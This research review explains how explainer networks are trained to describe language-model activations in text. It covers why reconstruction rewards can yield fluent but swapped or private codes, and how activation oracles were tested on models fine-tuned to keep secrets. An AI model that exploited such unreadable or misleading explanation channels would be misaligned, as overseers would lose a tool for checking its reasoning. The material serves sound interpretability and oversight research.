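# Keeping learned explanations of model reasoning readable and useful

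## What learned explanations are and why training can make them unreadable

A language model reads and writes text but computes with numbers. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A stack of layers then rewrites these lists in turn, mixing in information from earlier tokens, until the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model that researchers in this area often use, an activation has 3,584 entries. Those entries may encode the topic of the text, a guess about the user's occupation, or the rhyme on which the model will end its next line, but nobody can read this information just by looking at the numbers.

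A learned explanation is a text about an activation in one network, the target model, written by a second network, the explainer, that researchers have trained for the job. The target model stays frozen throughout. Any person or model that receives the text is a reader. Explainers are usually language models too, so they take tokens as input, and an activation is not a token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, put a placeholder token in the explainer's prompt and replace its embedding with the rescaled activation. The explainer then continues the prompt as it would any other.

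Training the explainer is harder. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so nobody can check an explanation against it directly. Explanations are usually scored instead by what a reader can do with them. In a natural language autoencoder, the reader is a third network, the reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The explainer is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several candidate explanations, each receives a reward based on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, and training makes the higher-scoring candidates more probable. The reconstructor is trained at the same time on the explainer's texts.

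Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their objective does not require the text to be readable, or even to be related in meaning to the activation. In some of their early runs, the explainer's text became garbled while the reconstruction score kept rising.

A learned explanation is text about a target model's reasoning that isn't part of the model's computation, so deleting it doesn't change the model's output. A chain of thought, by contrast, is the working that a model writes out before its answer. Its tokens go back into the model as input, so later computation uses them, and deleting a step can change the answer. The answer can still contradict the working. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly answering 48 to a problem for which its written calculations kept giving 24.

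A self-explanation is what the model writes when someone later asks why it answered as it did. Writing it takes new computation over the whole transcript, during which the model may combine clues that it had not combined while answering. The explanation is also useful only if the model reports honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give both points as reasons to prefer an explainer that receives a single activation. They offer the first as speculation, and that caution is justified because they also concede that an explainer could draw its own inferences and describe structure that the activation does not contain.

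### Readable, true, usable

An explanation is readable if a person can parse it. It is true if its claims about the target model are correct. It is usable if a reader that was not trained alongside the explainer does better at some task with the explanation than without it. An explanation can have some of these properties and lack others.

A printout of all 3,584 entries of an activation would be accurate, but no one could read it. An explanation can also be readable but false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) includes an explanation that makes nine claims about a conversation, one of which is that the user is asking about trademark compliance. Replacing "trademark" with "copyright" would make that claim false but leave the text just as fluent.

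An explanation can also be readable and true but useless, like Denamganaï's example, "the model is processing text". Such explanations are always available, because making a true explanation vaguer never makes it false. One of Denamganaï's measures of specificity is −log μ, where μ is the share of activations the explanation is true of. "The model is processing text" is true of all activations and scores 0, while an explanation true of one in a thousand scores about 6.9. A partly false explanation can still be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found explanations of text about a historical dynasty that named a king whom the text never mentioned. Reading one would still help someone guess the subject of the text.

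"True of the target model" doesn't specify which part of the model. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, truths that the activation itself determines, and truths about the whole computation, such as what the model plans or intends. A claim can be true of the input but not of the activation. For example, a conversation may have mentioned trademarks, but the activation may no longer carry that detail. Only claims about the input can be checked against a transcript, but people overseeing a model mostly want claims about its plans and intentions.

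### The recoding argument

The explainer E turns an activation h into a text E(h), and the reader R turns that text back into an activation. Training adjusts both E and R to lower the average squared error ‖h − R(E(h))‖².

Now take any rule π that turns each message into another message and that one can undo. Build a new explainer that writes π(E(h)) where the old one wrote E(h), and a new reader that first applies the inverse rule π⁻¹ and then reads as before. The new pair's reconstruction is

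R(π⁻¹(π(E(h)))) = R(E(h)),

which is the old pair's reconstruction, for every activation. The loss is the same and so is the reward. If the explainer samples its wording at random, the equality holds sample by sample. No amount of training data helps, because the two pairs score alike on all possible data. The rule π can be a cipher or a translation into gibberish, and it can also be a reshuffling of perfectly good English sentences among themselves.

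An example with two inputs shows the damage. Suppose half of all inputs are a story about a dog, with activation (1, 0), and half are a recipe, with activation (0, 1). The table gives the average squared error under four codes, both for the reader that trained with the explainer and for a person who knows both activations and interprets the words literally.

| Code | Text for the dog story | Text for the recipe | Error, trained reader | Error, person |
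|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | "a story about a dog" | "a recipe" | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped | "a recipe" | "a story about a dog" | 0 | 2 |
| Gibberish | "zub" | "kel" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Empty | "some text" | "some text" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Joint training rules out the empty code. If both inputs get the same message, a reader can do no better than guess the average, (0.5, 0.5), which is off by 0.5 every time. So the reward forces the explainer to use different messages for different activations. It doesn't depend on which message goes with which activation, so the honest, swapped and gibberish codes all score perfectly.

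The codes affect a human reader very differently. Gibberish is as useless to the reader as no explanation, and the reader knows it. The swapped code is worse than no explanation, with an error of 2 instead of 0.5, and the reader can't tell from the text that anything is wrong.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment that came close to the swap. The experimenters started one explainer on deliberately false descriptions of its inputs (the paper's example of a bad label is calling a baking recipe a text about dogs). After training, the explainer scored 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect reconstruction, against 0.70 for a normally started explainer, and 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The swap was incomplete because the false descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the input correctly, and the experimenters suspect that such correct details may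 account for much of the score.

It follows from this argument that a misleading code can score as well as an honest one, but not that training will find a misleading one. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes in all five standard training runs on synthetic data, while Denamganaï found little sign of them in a released explainer.

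### Lewis's signalling games

The philosopher David Lewis worked out the underlying problem in 1969, when he studied how words could come to mean anything without a prior agreement, which would itself need words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells his example. A sexton can see whether the redcoats are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. Paul Revere can't, but he can see the belfry, where the sexton hangs zero, one or two lanterns. Both men want Revere to do what the situation calls for. Any code that gives each situation a different signal works, as long as both men use the same code, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 codes that work perfectly. With ten situations and ten signals, there are 3,628,800.

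Skyrms (2008) concludes in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* that the meaning of a signal in such a game is purely conventional and depends on which equilibrium the players have settled into. An equilibrium is a state in which neither player gains by changing alone. With a code that works perfectly, a player who changes alone does strictly worse. In the two-input example, suppose that a pair has settled on the swapped labels and the explainer starts writing honest ones. The reader still decodes by the old rule, so the error jumps from 0 to 2, and training would penalize the explainer for the honest labels.

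Skyrms studies how senders and receivers arrive at a code by modeling populations in which successful strategies spread, using equations that also describe a limiting case of reinforcement learning. With two equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a code that works. The two possible codes are mirror images, so which one a population adopts depends on where it began. When one state is much more common than the other, some populations never develop a code, because receivers always act as if the common state holds and senders have no reason to signal. The outcome also depends on the starting point for neural networks learning to write paragraphs, though they are very different from these populations.

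Lewis later described a shared language as a convention of truthfulness and trust, in which speakers try to say only sentences that are true in the language and hearers believe them. A pair using the swapped code fits this description, but in the pair's language "a recipe" is true of dog stories. A person who reads the messages as English and believes them, as hearers normally do, is misled.

### What breaks the symmetry

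The recoding argument assumes that every code carries the same penalty, that the networks can learn any of them, and that the reader is free to adapt. Designers of explainers can undermine each assumption, with rather different results.

A prior toward language penalises some codes more than others. Designers can start the explainer on readable examples (a warm start) and penalise it for drifting from a reference model's text probabilities (a KL penalty). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that this combination was enough to keep their explanations readable, though they think enough optimisation would probably break it eventually. The KL penalty discourages gibberish directly, because gibberish is improbable text. But a penalty that depends only on the text does nothing to prevent the swap, because both codes use "a recipe" half the time and "a story about a dog" the other half, and so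 receive the same penalty.

A reference model that also receives the activation could penalize wrong labels. Skyrms analyses a game of this form, in which a sender loses 0.3 for using a signal in the wrong state. The honest code then has the highest payoff, but the swapped code, which uses every signal in the wrong state, can still persist. With Skyrms's numbers, a sender who is understood through the swapped code gets a payoff of 1.7. If that sender alone switches to the right signals, the receiver misunderstands every time and the payoff falls to 1. The sender would gain by switching alone only if the penalty exceeded 1, the full value of being understood. Starting with honest labels may help where the penalty does not, because a pair that starts with them is at least as hard to dislodge as a pair that starts with swapped labels.

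Limited capacity works against elaborate codes, because the explainer has to compute the recoding and the reconstructor has to undo it. Swapping two labels, such as "trademark" and "copyright", would take hardly any capacity, but recoding all of English would take a great deal. The explainer and reconstructor also typically begin as copies of the target model, so the word "dog" already has its usual associations in both, and a wholesale reshuffling would mean unlearning them. These obstacles make large recodings somewhat less likely but do very little to prevent small ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that two full language models are expressive enough to sustain a code that no human could interpret, and larger models presumably have more capacity for one.

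The most direct remedy is a reader that already knows the language and does not adapt to the explainer. Such a reader does not apply π⁻¹, so the right-hand column of the table becomes the training signal: 0 for the honest code, 0.5 for gibberish, and 2 for the swap. Game theorists call this setting a reference game, which *Reasoning in Reference Games* defines as a signalling game whose signals already have a conventionally recognised meaning. Denamganaï connects it to zero-shot coordination, the problem of training agents to work with partners they have never met, and observes that an explainer that trains with one reconstructor and then explains to a human faces this problem.

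However, a fixed reader breaks the symmetry only between words it can tell apart. If it reconstructs the same activation from "trademark" as from "copyright", both words earn the same reward, so training does not push the explainer toward the correct one.

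## Choosing what to train the explainer on

Nobody can check an explanation directly against the activation, so developers have to score a substitute. Most work so far uses one of two substitutes. Some developers choose cases where they already know a fact that the activation should contain, and train the explainer to state it. Others use no labels and score how well a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the text.

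### Labelled answers

The simplest way to know a fact about an activation is to put that fact there through an instruction. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) give the target model an instruction, such as to adopt a certain personality, and let a conversation follow. They record the activations and pair them with a question about the assistant's behaviour. The instruction determines the right answer. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, a commercial language model writes the instructions, questions and answers. The explainer starts as a copy of the target model, receives the activations and the question, and is trained by ordinary supervised learning to make the tokens of the reference answer more probable.

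The activations at the instruction's tokens probably reveal its words, so an explainer given them could just copy the instruction, which would defeat the purpose of the training. Pan and colleagues therefore withhold those activations in some examples, and the explainer has to find traces of the instruction in the conversation that follows.

The dataset has only 16,732 question-answer pairs, but the results were good for their time. The explainer beat GPT-4 by 10.8 points at working out hidden system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It beat linear probes by 32.2 points and Patchscopes by 38.2 points at extracting facts from activations. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained on activations to detect a single property. Patchscopes also puts an activation into a model's prompt and asks about it, but the model has had no training for the task.

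Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, asked whether such an explainer could answer questions very unlike the ones it trained on. Their activation oracles learn from three kinds of example:

- the LatentQA questions about hidden instructions;
- yes/no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, such as "Is this sentiment positive?";
- context prediction, in which the explainer sees activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them.

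Context prediction makes up about 60% of the roughly one million examples. It needs no annotator, because any text already contains the answers. It also seems to help. With the total held at 400,000 examples, a mixture that included context prediction beat one with only the other two kinds on most evaluations. Training takes little compute, at 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on one H200 for Llama-3.3-70B, or the equivalent spread over several GPUs.

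The main tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one test, Taboo, each of 20 models gives the user hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle receives activations from a prompt that doesn't contain the word and must name the word. It succeeded 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that follow a hidden encoded instruction, the margin was smaller, 59% against 52%. Across four tasks, the oracles matched or beat every earlier interpretability method, but on one task a method that doesn't use the model's internals did better. For the secret-keeping models, the best such method was having the model continue a message that begins "The secret is...".

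These tests are harder than they may look, because the oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, before anyone fine-tuned a secret into it. Karvonen and colleagues also ran a test in which recovering the prompt would not help. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, gave each model only the words "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle for that person's favourite food, sport and so on. For the open models, accuracy was about 5% with no oracle training and about 14% with the full training mixture. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. Accuracy may be low partly because the target models had not firmly encoded the facts. They could answer open questions about the biographies more than 80% of the time, but were close to chance on the same facts posed as yes/no questions.

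Training on labelled answers can teach the explainer to guess as well as to read activations, because the label describes the prompt and nobody checks that the activation still contains the fact. Suppose the target model's activation at some later token no longer contains the instruction. Training still pushes the explainer towards the reference answer, which it can make more probable only by guessing from the question and from what answers usually look like. It then states these guesses as confidently as what it reads from the activation. Karvonen and colleagues report frequent wrong guesses, and note that they didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty.

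*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* gives a less favourable account of the same tool. In its tests, the released Qwen3 oracles often gave answers that were too vague to be falsifiable or, when pressed to be specific, confidently false. Many apparent successes were explained by text inversion, in which the oracle recovers the text near the activation and paraphrases it. One would expect this from a training mixture dominated by context prediction. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes work out an answer that the target model never reached.

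The remedies so far change the training data. *Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes that training questions should be solvable from the activation but not answerable by text inversion. To make questions solvable, it recommends using text that the target model wrote itself. If another model wrote the reply, the target's activations may contain no reason for it, so a question about the reason may be unanswerable. The reductions in vagueness and hallucination were significant but modest.

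### Labels from experiments on the target model

A planted instruction is a fact about the input, but people who oversee a model would rather know about its computation. Experiments can reveal some facts about that computation. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use three kinds of experiments to produce labels.

In activation patching, they run the target model on "Paris is the capital of" but replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The label records whether the answer changes, and to what. In input ablation, they add a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question, and the label records what happens to the answer when they take the hint away. The remaining task concerns features, which are directions in activation space found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down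 into many components that are often easier to interpret. Here the label is a short description of the inputs that activate the feature, such as "city names". If T(M, q) is the result of running experiment q on target model M, the explainer trains to minimise

−log p(T(M, q) | q),

which is the usual loss for predicting text, with the experimental result as the text.

The next table gives scores for explaining Qwen3-8B. An answer is an exact match only if the explainer is right about both whether the output changes and what it becomes.

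| Explainer | Patching, exact match | Ablation, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The bottom row shows how little a model can report about itself without training. Removing the hint changed the answer in about half of cases, but untrained Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6%.

Li and colleagues interpret the gap between the top two rows as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain itself better than another model can. But the feature results suggest that the explainer doesn't have to be the same model. Llama-3-8B described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did (77.0 against 76.2 on a 100-point scale). The far larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but its score rose to 74.1 when the experimenters first trained a linear map from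 the small model's activations to the large one's. The similarity between the two models' activations seems to be what matters, as Li and colleagues also suggest. Both interpretations support building an explainer from the target model or a close relative. This also saves data. With 0.8% of the training features, the Llama-3.1-8B explainer reached 71% of its final score, while a Qwen3-8B explainer reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

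With experimental labels, unlike planted facts, anyone who doubts an explainer's answer can run the experiment. But the labels' coverage is narrow. Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each type of question, and an explainer that predicts patching results for sentences about capitals may fail to predict them for a long conversation. The labels' quality also depends on the procedure that produced them. On one measure, the trained explainer's feature descriptions slightly outscored the reference descriptions, 45.1 to 43.3, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise in the reference set. A predictor that is exactly right 64% of the time can help someone decide which of a thousand experiments to run, but it can't replace those experiments. Li and colleagues insist on checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

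### Reconstruction

Every method that trains on labelled data is limited to cases where researchers can find out the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed the natural language autoencoder to remove that limit. Apart from the summaries used for its warm start, it needs only a target model and a large amount of text.

1. The frozen target model reads a passage. The developers record its activation h at layer l and one token, and rescale h to length 1. For the Claude models on which they ran their main evaluations, l was about two-thirds of the way through the network.
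2. The explainer, which has the same architecture as the target, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and samples several explanations.
3. The reconstructor reads each explanation z inside another fixed prompt. It has only the first l layers of the target's architecture. A learned affine map (multiplication by a matrix, plus a constant vector) turns its activation at the final token into the reconstruction R(z).
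4. The squared error ‖h − R(z)‖² gives the loss for the reconstructor and, with its sign reversed, the reward for the explainer.
5. Both networks update.

Truncating the reconstructor to the target's first l layers makes sense because those layers produced h when processing a text. From an explanation, they produce a vector in the same space, which the affine map only has to adjust. Truncation also saves memory. In the released pair for Llama-3.3-70B, which the account kitft lists in *NLA Models*, the explainer has 71 billion parameters and the reconstructor has 47 billion.

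Step 5 updates the reconstructor and the explainer differently. The reconstructor learns by plain regression, with explanations as inputs and the original activations as targets. The explainer needs reinforcement learning because its parameters affect the error only through sampled text, and the choice of one word over another has no gradient. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares explanations of the same activation with one another.

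Suppose four explanations of one activation lead to errors of 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.20. The rewards are the negatives of these errors, so their average is −0.15. The best explanation's reward is 0.05 above the average, and the worst's is 0.05 below it. Standard GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.035, to get scores of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update then makes the best text more probable and the worst less probable. Every token in a text gets the same score, so if the best explanation correctly identifies a recipe but also invents a cookbook title, training reinforces both.

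Neither update passes gradients to the other network. The reconstructor used to score the explainer's output stays fixed within a step but adapts over many steps, and the recoding argument depends on this adaptation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compute the reward from the logarithm of the error and subtract a KL penalty. They introduced the logarithm because a few activations in Gemma-3-27B were far longer than the rest and produced huge errors. They now rescale every activation to length 1, so that reason no longer applies. Informal experiments suggest that dropping the logarithm slows training but gives noticeably better writing at the same reconstruction quality, so a new project might be better off without it.

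### Measuring reconstruction

Raw squared error is hard to interpret, since it depends on how much the activations vary to begin with. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) corrects for this by comparing the reconstructor with a lazy rival that always guesses the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

If the activations have a variance of 0.50, which is the average squared error from always guessing their mean, and the reconstructor's average squared error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and a reconstructor that does worse than guessing the mean scores below 0.

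Some projects instead report cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and the two scales are easy to confuse. For vectors of length 1, the squared error equals 2 − 2c, where c is the cosine similarity. A cosine of 0.8 therefore means an error of 0.40, which gives an FVE of only 0.20 if the variance is 0.50. A constant guess also scores surprisingly well on the cosine scale. With a variance of 0.50, the mean activation has length √0.50, so always guessing its direction gives an average cosine of about 0.71.

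After the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically see an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6 to 0.8 in the autoencoders they evaluate. FVE rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of steps. Other runs end in the same range. The model card *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* reports 0.752 for the released Qwen2.5-7B pair, measured on the kind of text it was trained on. In *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, an outside developer, ceselder, reports a rise from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps.

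FVE is a reasonable measure of progress within one training run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a grader could recover known facts, such as a user's occupation, from the explanations, and scores rose with FVE for all three Claude models they tried. Some of the gains were small. On a classification test, explanations of Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% over the whole of training. FVE is a poor way to compare explainers for different models. The Opus 4.6 explainer had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, yet it did best on four of the five tests. (The target models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that a lower FVE is better.)

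There is also reason to expect FVE to miss things that matter, because it weights each piece of information by how much of the variance it accounts for, regardless of its importance to an overseer. If the target's suspicion that it is being tested accounts for a thousandth of the variance, an explanation that omits it loses about 0.001 of FVE. Omitting the genre of the text, or its last few words, may lose a hundred times as much.

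### What reconstruction costs

For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. It took 1.5 days on 16 H100 GPUs across two machines, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start. Karvonen and colleagues trained an activation oracle for a model more than twice as large in 90 GPU-hours, on somewhat better GPUs.

Using the explainer also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider that roughly the practical limit. Many transcripts in real audits are longer, so auditors have to choose which parts to explain. Running the explainer on every token while a target model is in training is infeasible for now, but linear probes might need little enough compute for this.

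### What reconstruction rewards

Several researchers arrived at the idea independently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt with proposing a similar architecture, the Consistency Lens, in 2023. More recently, Chalnev developed nearly the same method on a much smaller budget in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* and was more open than most about its problems.

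Chalnev trained an explainer on the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, starting with about 50,000 labelled and context-prediction examples. The explainer then went through 4,000 steps of GRPO with four candidate descriptions per activation, a KL penalty, and cosine similarity as the reward. Descriptions ran to 128 tokens, and the final cosine similarity was around 0.8. When Chalnev encoded descriptions of 1,000 activations back into vectors, the nearest activation was the right one 95.7% of the time. Descriptions written in a private code would also pass this test, which, as Chalnev says, mostly confirms that the loop works.

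The descriptions usually matched the general situation but got the details wrong. For example, at one point in a word problem where Alice gives Bob apples, the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. To measure how much information the descriptions lost, Chalnev had GPT-5 answer yes/no questions from them and compared its accuracy with that of linear probes on the same activations.

| Property, final token | Linear probe | GPT-5 reading the description |
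|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Sports news or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language, explainer trained on English | 99.5% | 50.7% |
| Language, explainer trained on several languages | 99.5% | 78.5% |

An explainer trained only on English text produces descriptions that preserve the topic and most of the grammar but don't make the language clear. The descriptions were worse for arithmetic. On problems with two-digit answers, they never contained the right answer, although a probe recovered its first digit from the activation every time.

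Chalnev argues that the reward favors any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, whether or not that text describes the activation. Since the reconstructor is a version of the target model, the original input is an obvious candidate, and an explainer can score well by guessing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some of this in explanations that quote sentences from the context. They point out that full copying is impossible in their set-up because the explanations are shorter than the passages, and they suggest that describing the model's internal processing may score better when space is so limited. That is possible, but a loose paraphrase of the input fits easily into 500 tokens, so the length limit doesn't rule out guessing the input.

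An explainer that guesses the input also has more to base its own inferences on. Given an activation from the middle of a calculation, it might solve the problem itself and report the solution, and readers couldn't tell whether the target had reached that solution yet. Training on labelled answers has this problem too, but developers can at least choose questions that the explainer couldn't answer from the text, whereas reconstruction involves no questions.

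### Open summaries and answers to set questions

Training the explainer on reconstruction tends to produce open summaries, whose topics are left to the explainer, while labelled training tends to produce answers to questions that somebody else has set.

A question can suggest its own answer to the explainer. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to users writing in English, and open summaries of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply and before any obvious cue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that anyone would have thought to ask about Russian. If someone had, a "yes" would have been weaker evidence than the open summaries, because the explainer could have answered yes based on the question alone, without using the activations.

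A yes to a direct question is weaker evidence than a mention in an open summary, and how much weaker depends on how often the explainer is wrong. Suppose an explainer answers yes to "Does the model take the user for a Russian speaker?" in 90% of the cases where that is true and 60% of the cases where it is false. A yes then multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5. If open summaries mention Russian in 30% of the true cases and 1% of the false ones, a mention multiplies the odds by 30. A summary that doesn't mention Russian multiplies the odds by only about 0.7 (70/99), while a no to the direct question cuts them to a quarter (10/40). With rates like these, open summaries are better for discovering something, and direct questions are better for ruling it out. Developers can estimate the real rates by asking the same question about activations from unrelated texts, and the explainer's answers are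 hard to interpret until they do.

The wording of questions also affects scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their Opus 4.6 explainers on the LatentQA data to make them answer questions, and simple rewording raised or lowered scores by about 10 points. One test compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which nearly states the answer. The experimenters also found the question-answering versions' confabulations harder to recognize. When asked about a reply to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one version produced a theory about memorable brand names. Open summaries also include made-up details, but there is no question to build a story around.

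The same experiment tested whether training an explainer on reconstruction prepares it to answer questions. It was better than no preparation, but more of it didn't reliably help, and the explainer sometimes did better after the warm start alone than after further reinforcement learning. Explainers trained instead to reproduce the tokens before an activation often did about as well and took less compute to train. But after two or three million such examples, some of them ignored the question on one test and reproduced text instead. For anyone who mainly wants answers, reconstruction training isn't currently worth the extra compute.

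An open summary can reveal a property only if it mentions that property, a weakness shown by Chalnev's comparison with probes. GPT-5 could hardly name the language of a passage from a description that never mentioned it. A set question at least gets the explainer to address the property.

### Which signal suits which purpose

| Purpose | Signal | Main thing to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ask many different questions about a model's instructions, persona or knowledge | Labelled answers, with context prediction mixed in | How often the explainer gives the same answer when it's false |
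| Predict what would happen if an activation or part of the input changed | Results of experiments on the target model | A sample of the predictions, by running the experiments |
| Find out what is going on when nobody knows what to ask | Reconstruction | Whether the words mean what they say, and whether each claim is true |

Some purposes need no explainer. If the question is fixed and there are plenty of labelled examples, a linear probe takes almost no effort to run, and it beat the written descriptions on every property Chalnev tried. Asking the target model directly takes even less effort. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle could detect hallucinations from a single activation, but that simple prompting also worked well. An explainer is more likely to be worth training when the questions keep changing or when the target model might not answer honestly.

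If the explainer is meant to help someone predict what the target model will do, developers may do better to reward the explainer for a reader's correct predictions, because none of these signals rewards that directly.

Auditors can also combine these signals. In the case of the Russian replies, the summaries suggested that the model had fixed on the user's supposed native language. Investigators looked for a cause and confirmed this hypothesis when they found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. Where there's no such record to consult, an auditor could test a claim from an open summary by patching or ablation. A second explainer is a weaker check because it may well make the same plausible guess if it started as a copy of the same target model.

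## Putting activations and words in a shared embedding

A language model's embedding table turns each input token into a vector, and its unembedding matrix turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The activations in between have as many entries as a token's embedding, so a developer can substitute one for a token's embedding or compare it with the vectors for words. But a direction that represents "dog" at layer 20 may represent something else at layer 1, so whether the result is meaningful depends on the network that processes it.

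Sharing an embedding can therefore mean starting the networks with the same tables and weights, placing an activation among word embeddings, using the output vocabulary as a dictionary for activations, or building the message from a fixed set of learned concepts.

### Starting from copies

If the explainer and the reader begin as copies of the target model, all three use the same tokenizer and token embeddings. Their activations also start out alike, which seems to matter a lot. A large Llama model explained a small one's features much better after Li and colleagues trained a linear map between the two models' activations.

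The likeness seems to persist through some further training of the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues usually build their explainers from an early version of a Claude model, and these explainers also appear to work on the pretrained model and on other versions fine-tuned from it. They didn't study this carefully, so anyone who reuses an explainer on a later version should test it again.

Copying alone doesn't produce a working explainer, because a fresh copy has never been given a layer-20 activation in place of a word. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies, the explainer wrote nonsense and training was unstable. The copy first has to learn from example explanations that it should describe the activation in its prompt.

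### Inserting an activation in place of a word

For a target model's layer l, the insertion goes as follows:

1. Run the target over a large sample of text, record the length (norm) of its activations at layer l, and take the 75th percentile of these lengths. Call it α.
2. Divide the activation to be explained by its own length, so that its length becomes 1.
3. Multiply it by α.
4. Optionally, pass the result through a learned affine map, which can also adjust the scale.
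5. Put the vector in place of the placeholder's embedding in the explainer's prompt.

If α is 60 and the activation has length 48, the explainer receives the activation multiplied by 1.25. Step 2 discards the original length, so the explainer can't report anything that the target encodes in length alone.

In the open models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used, α is much larger than the length of a typical token embedding. They suspect that a large vector passes through the explainer's early layers almost unchanged and reaches the depth at which the weights can use it. This is plausible because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and most current models normalise the input before computing that output, so a longer vector doesn't lead to a larger addition. Suppose the early layers together add a vector of length 5 at right angles to the inserted one. This turns an inserted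 vector of length 1 by 79 degrees, which makes it hardly recognisable, but turns one of length 50 by only 6 degrees.

The 75th percentile is a rule of thumb from low-compute tests. At each scale, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the explainer once on the right summaries and once on randomised ones, then compared the final losses. If the explainer can't read the vector, the right summaries are no easier to learn than random ones, so a wide gap means the explainer is getting information from the vector. The test is imperfect because a larger scale also changes the loss at the start of training. The best scale was fairly stable across models, but the explainer is sensitive to it, so developers should measure α again when they change layer or model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues weakly recommend the affine map, which gave a small improvement in informal experiments.

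### Reading activations through the output vocabulary

The logit lens needs no explainer at all. It applies the unembedding matrix W to an activation h from an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last:

softmax(W · norm(h)).

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top few tokens serve as a description of the activation. This works if the intermediate layer uses the same directions as the last one, which is roughly true in late layers and less true in earlier ones.

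*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), corrects for the difference with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change to the activation h would change the last layer's activations at the same and later tokens. They average the resulting matrices over a thousand prompts into one matrix J, and read the activation as softmax(W · norm(Jh)). Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The older tuned lens instead fits its matrix to the model's final predictions. The researchers found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the intermediate steps.

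In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the copied sentence, the Jacobian lens gave "arithmetic" at earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". None of these words appeared in the output.

The researchers also tested whether these word directions affect the model's answers. They split the vectors for various concepts into two parts, one built from 16 word directions and the other containing the remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of each vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to swap its choice for another by changing one of the two parts. Changing the small part brought the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the large remainder. Using the word directions themselves did so in 88%.

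The part of an activation that the model is ready to put into words can control what the model reports even if it is small. Across whole activations, the corresponding part never exceeded 10% of the variance, so reconstruction training gives it little weight.

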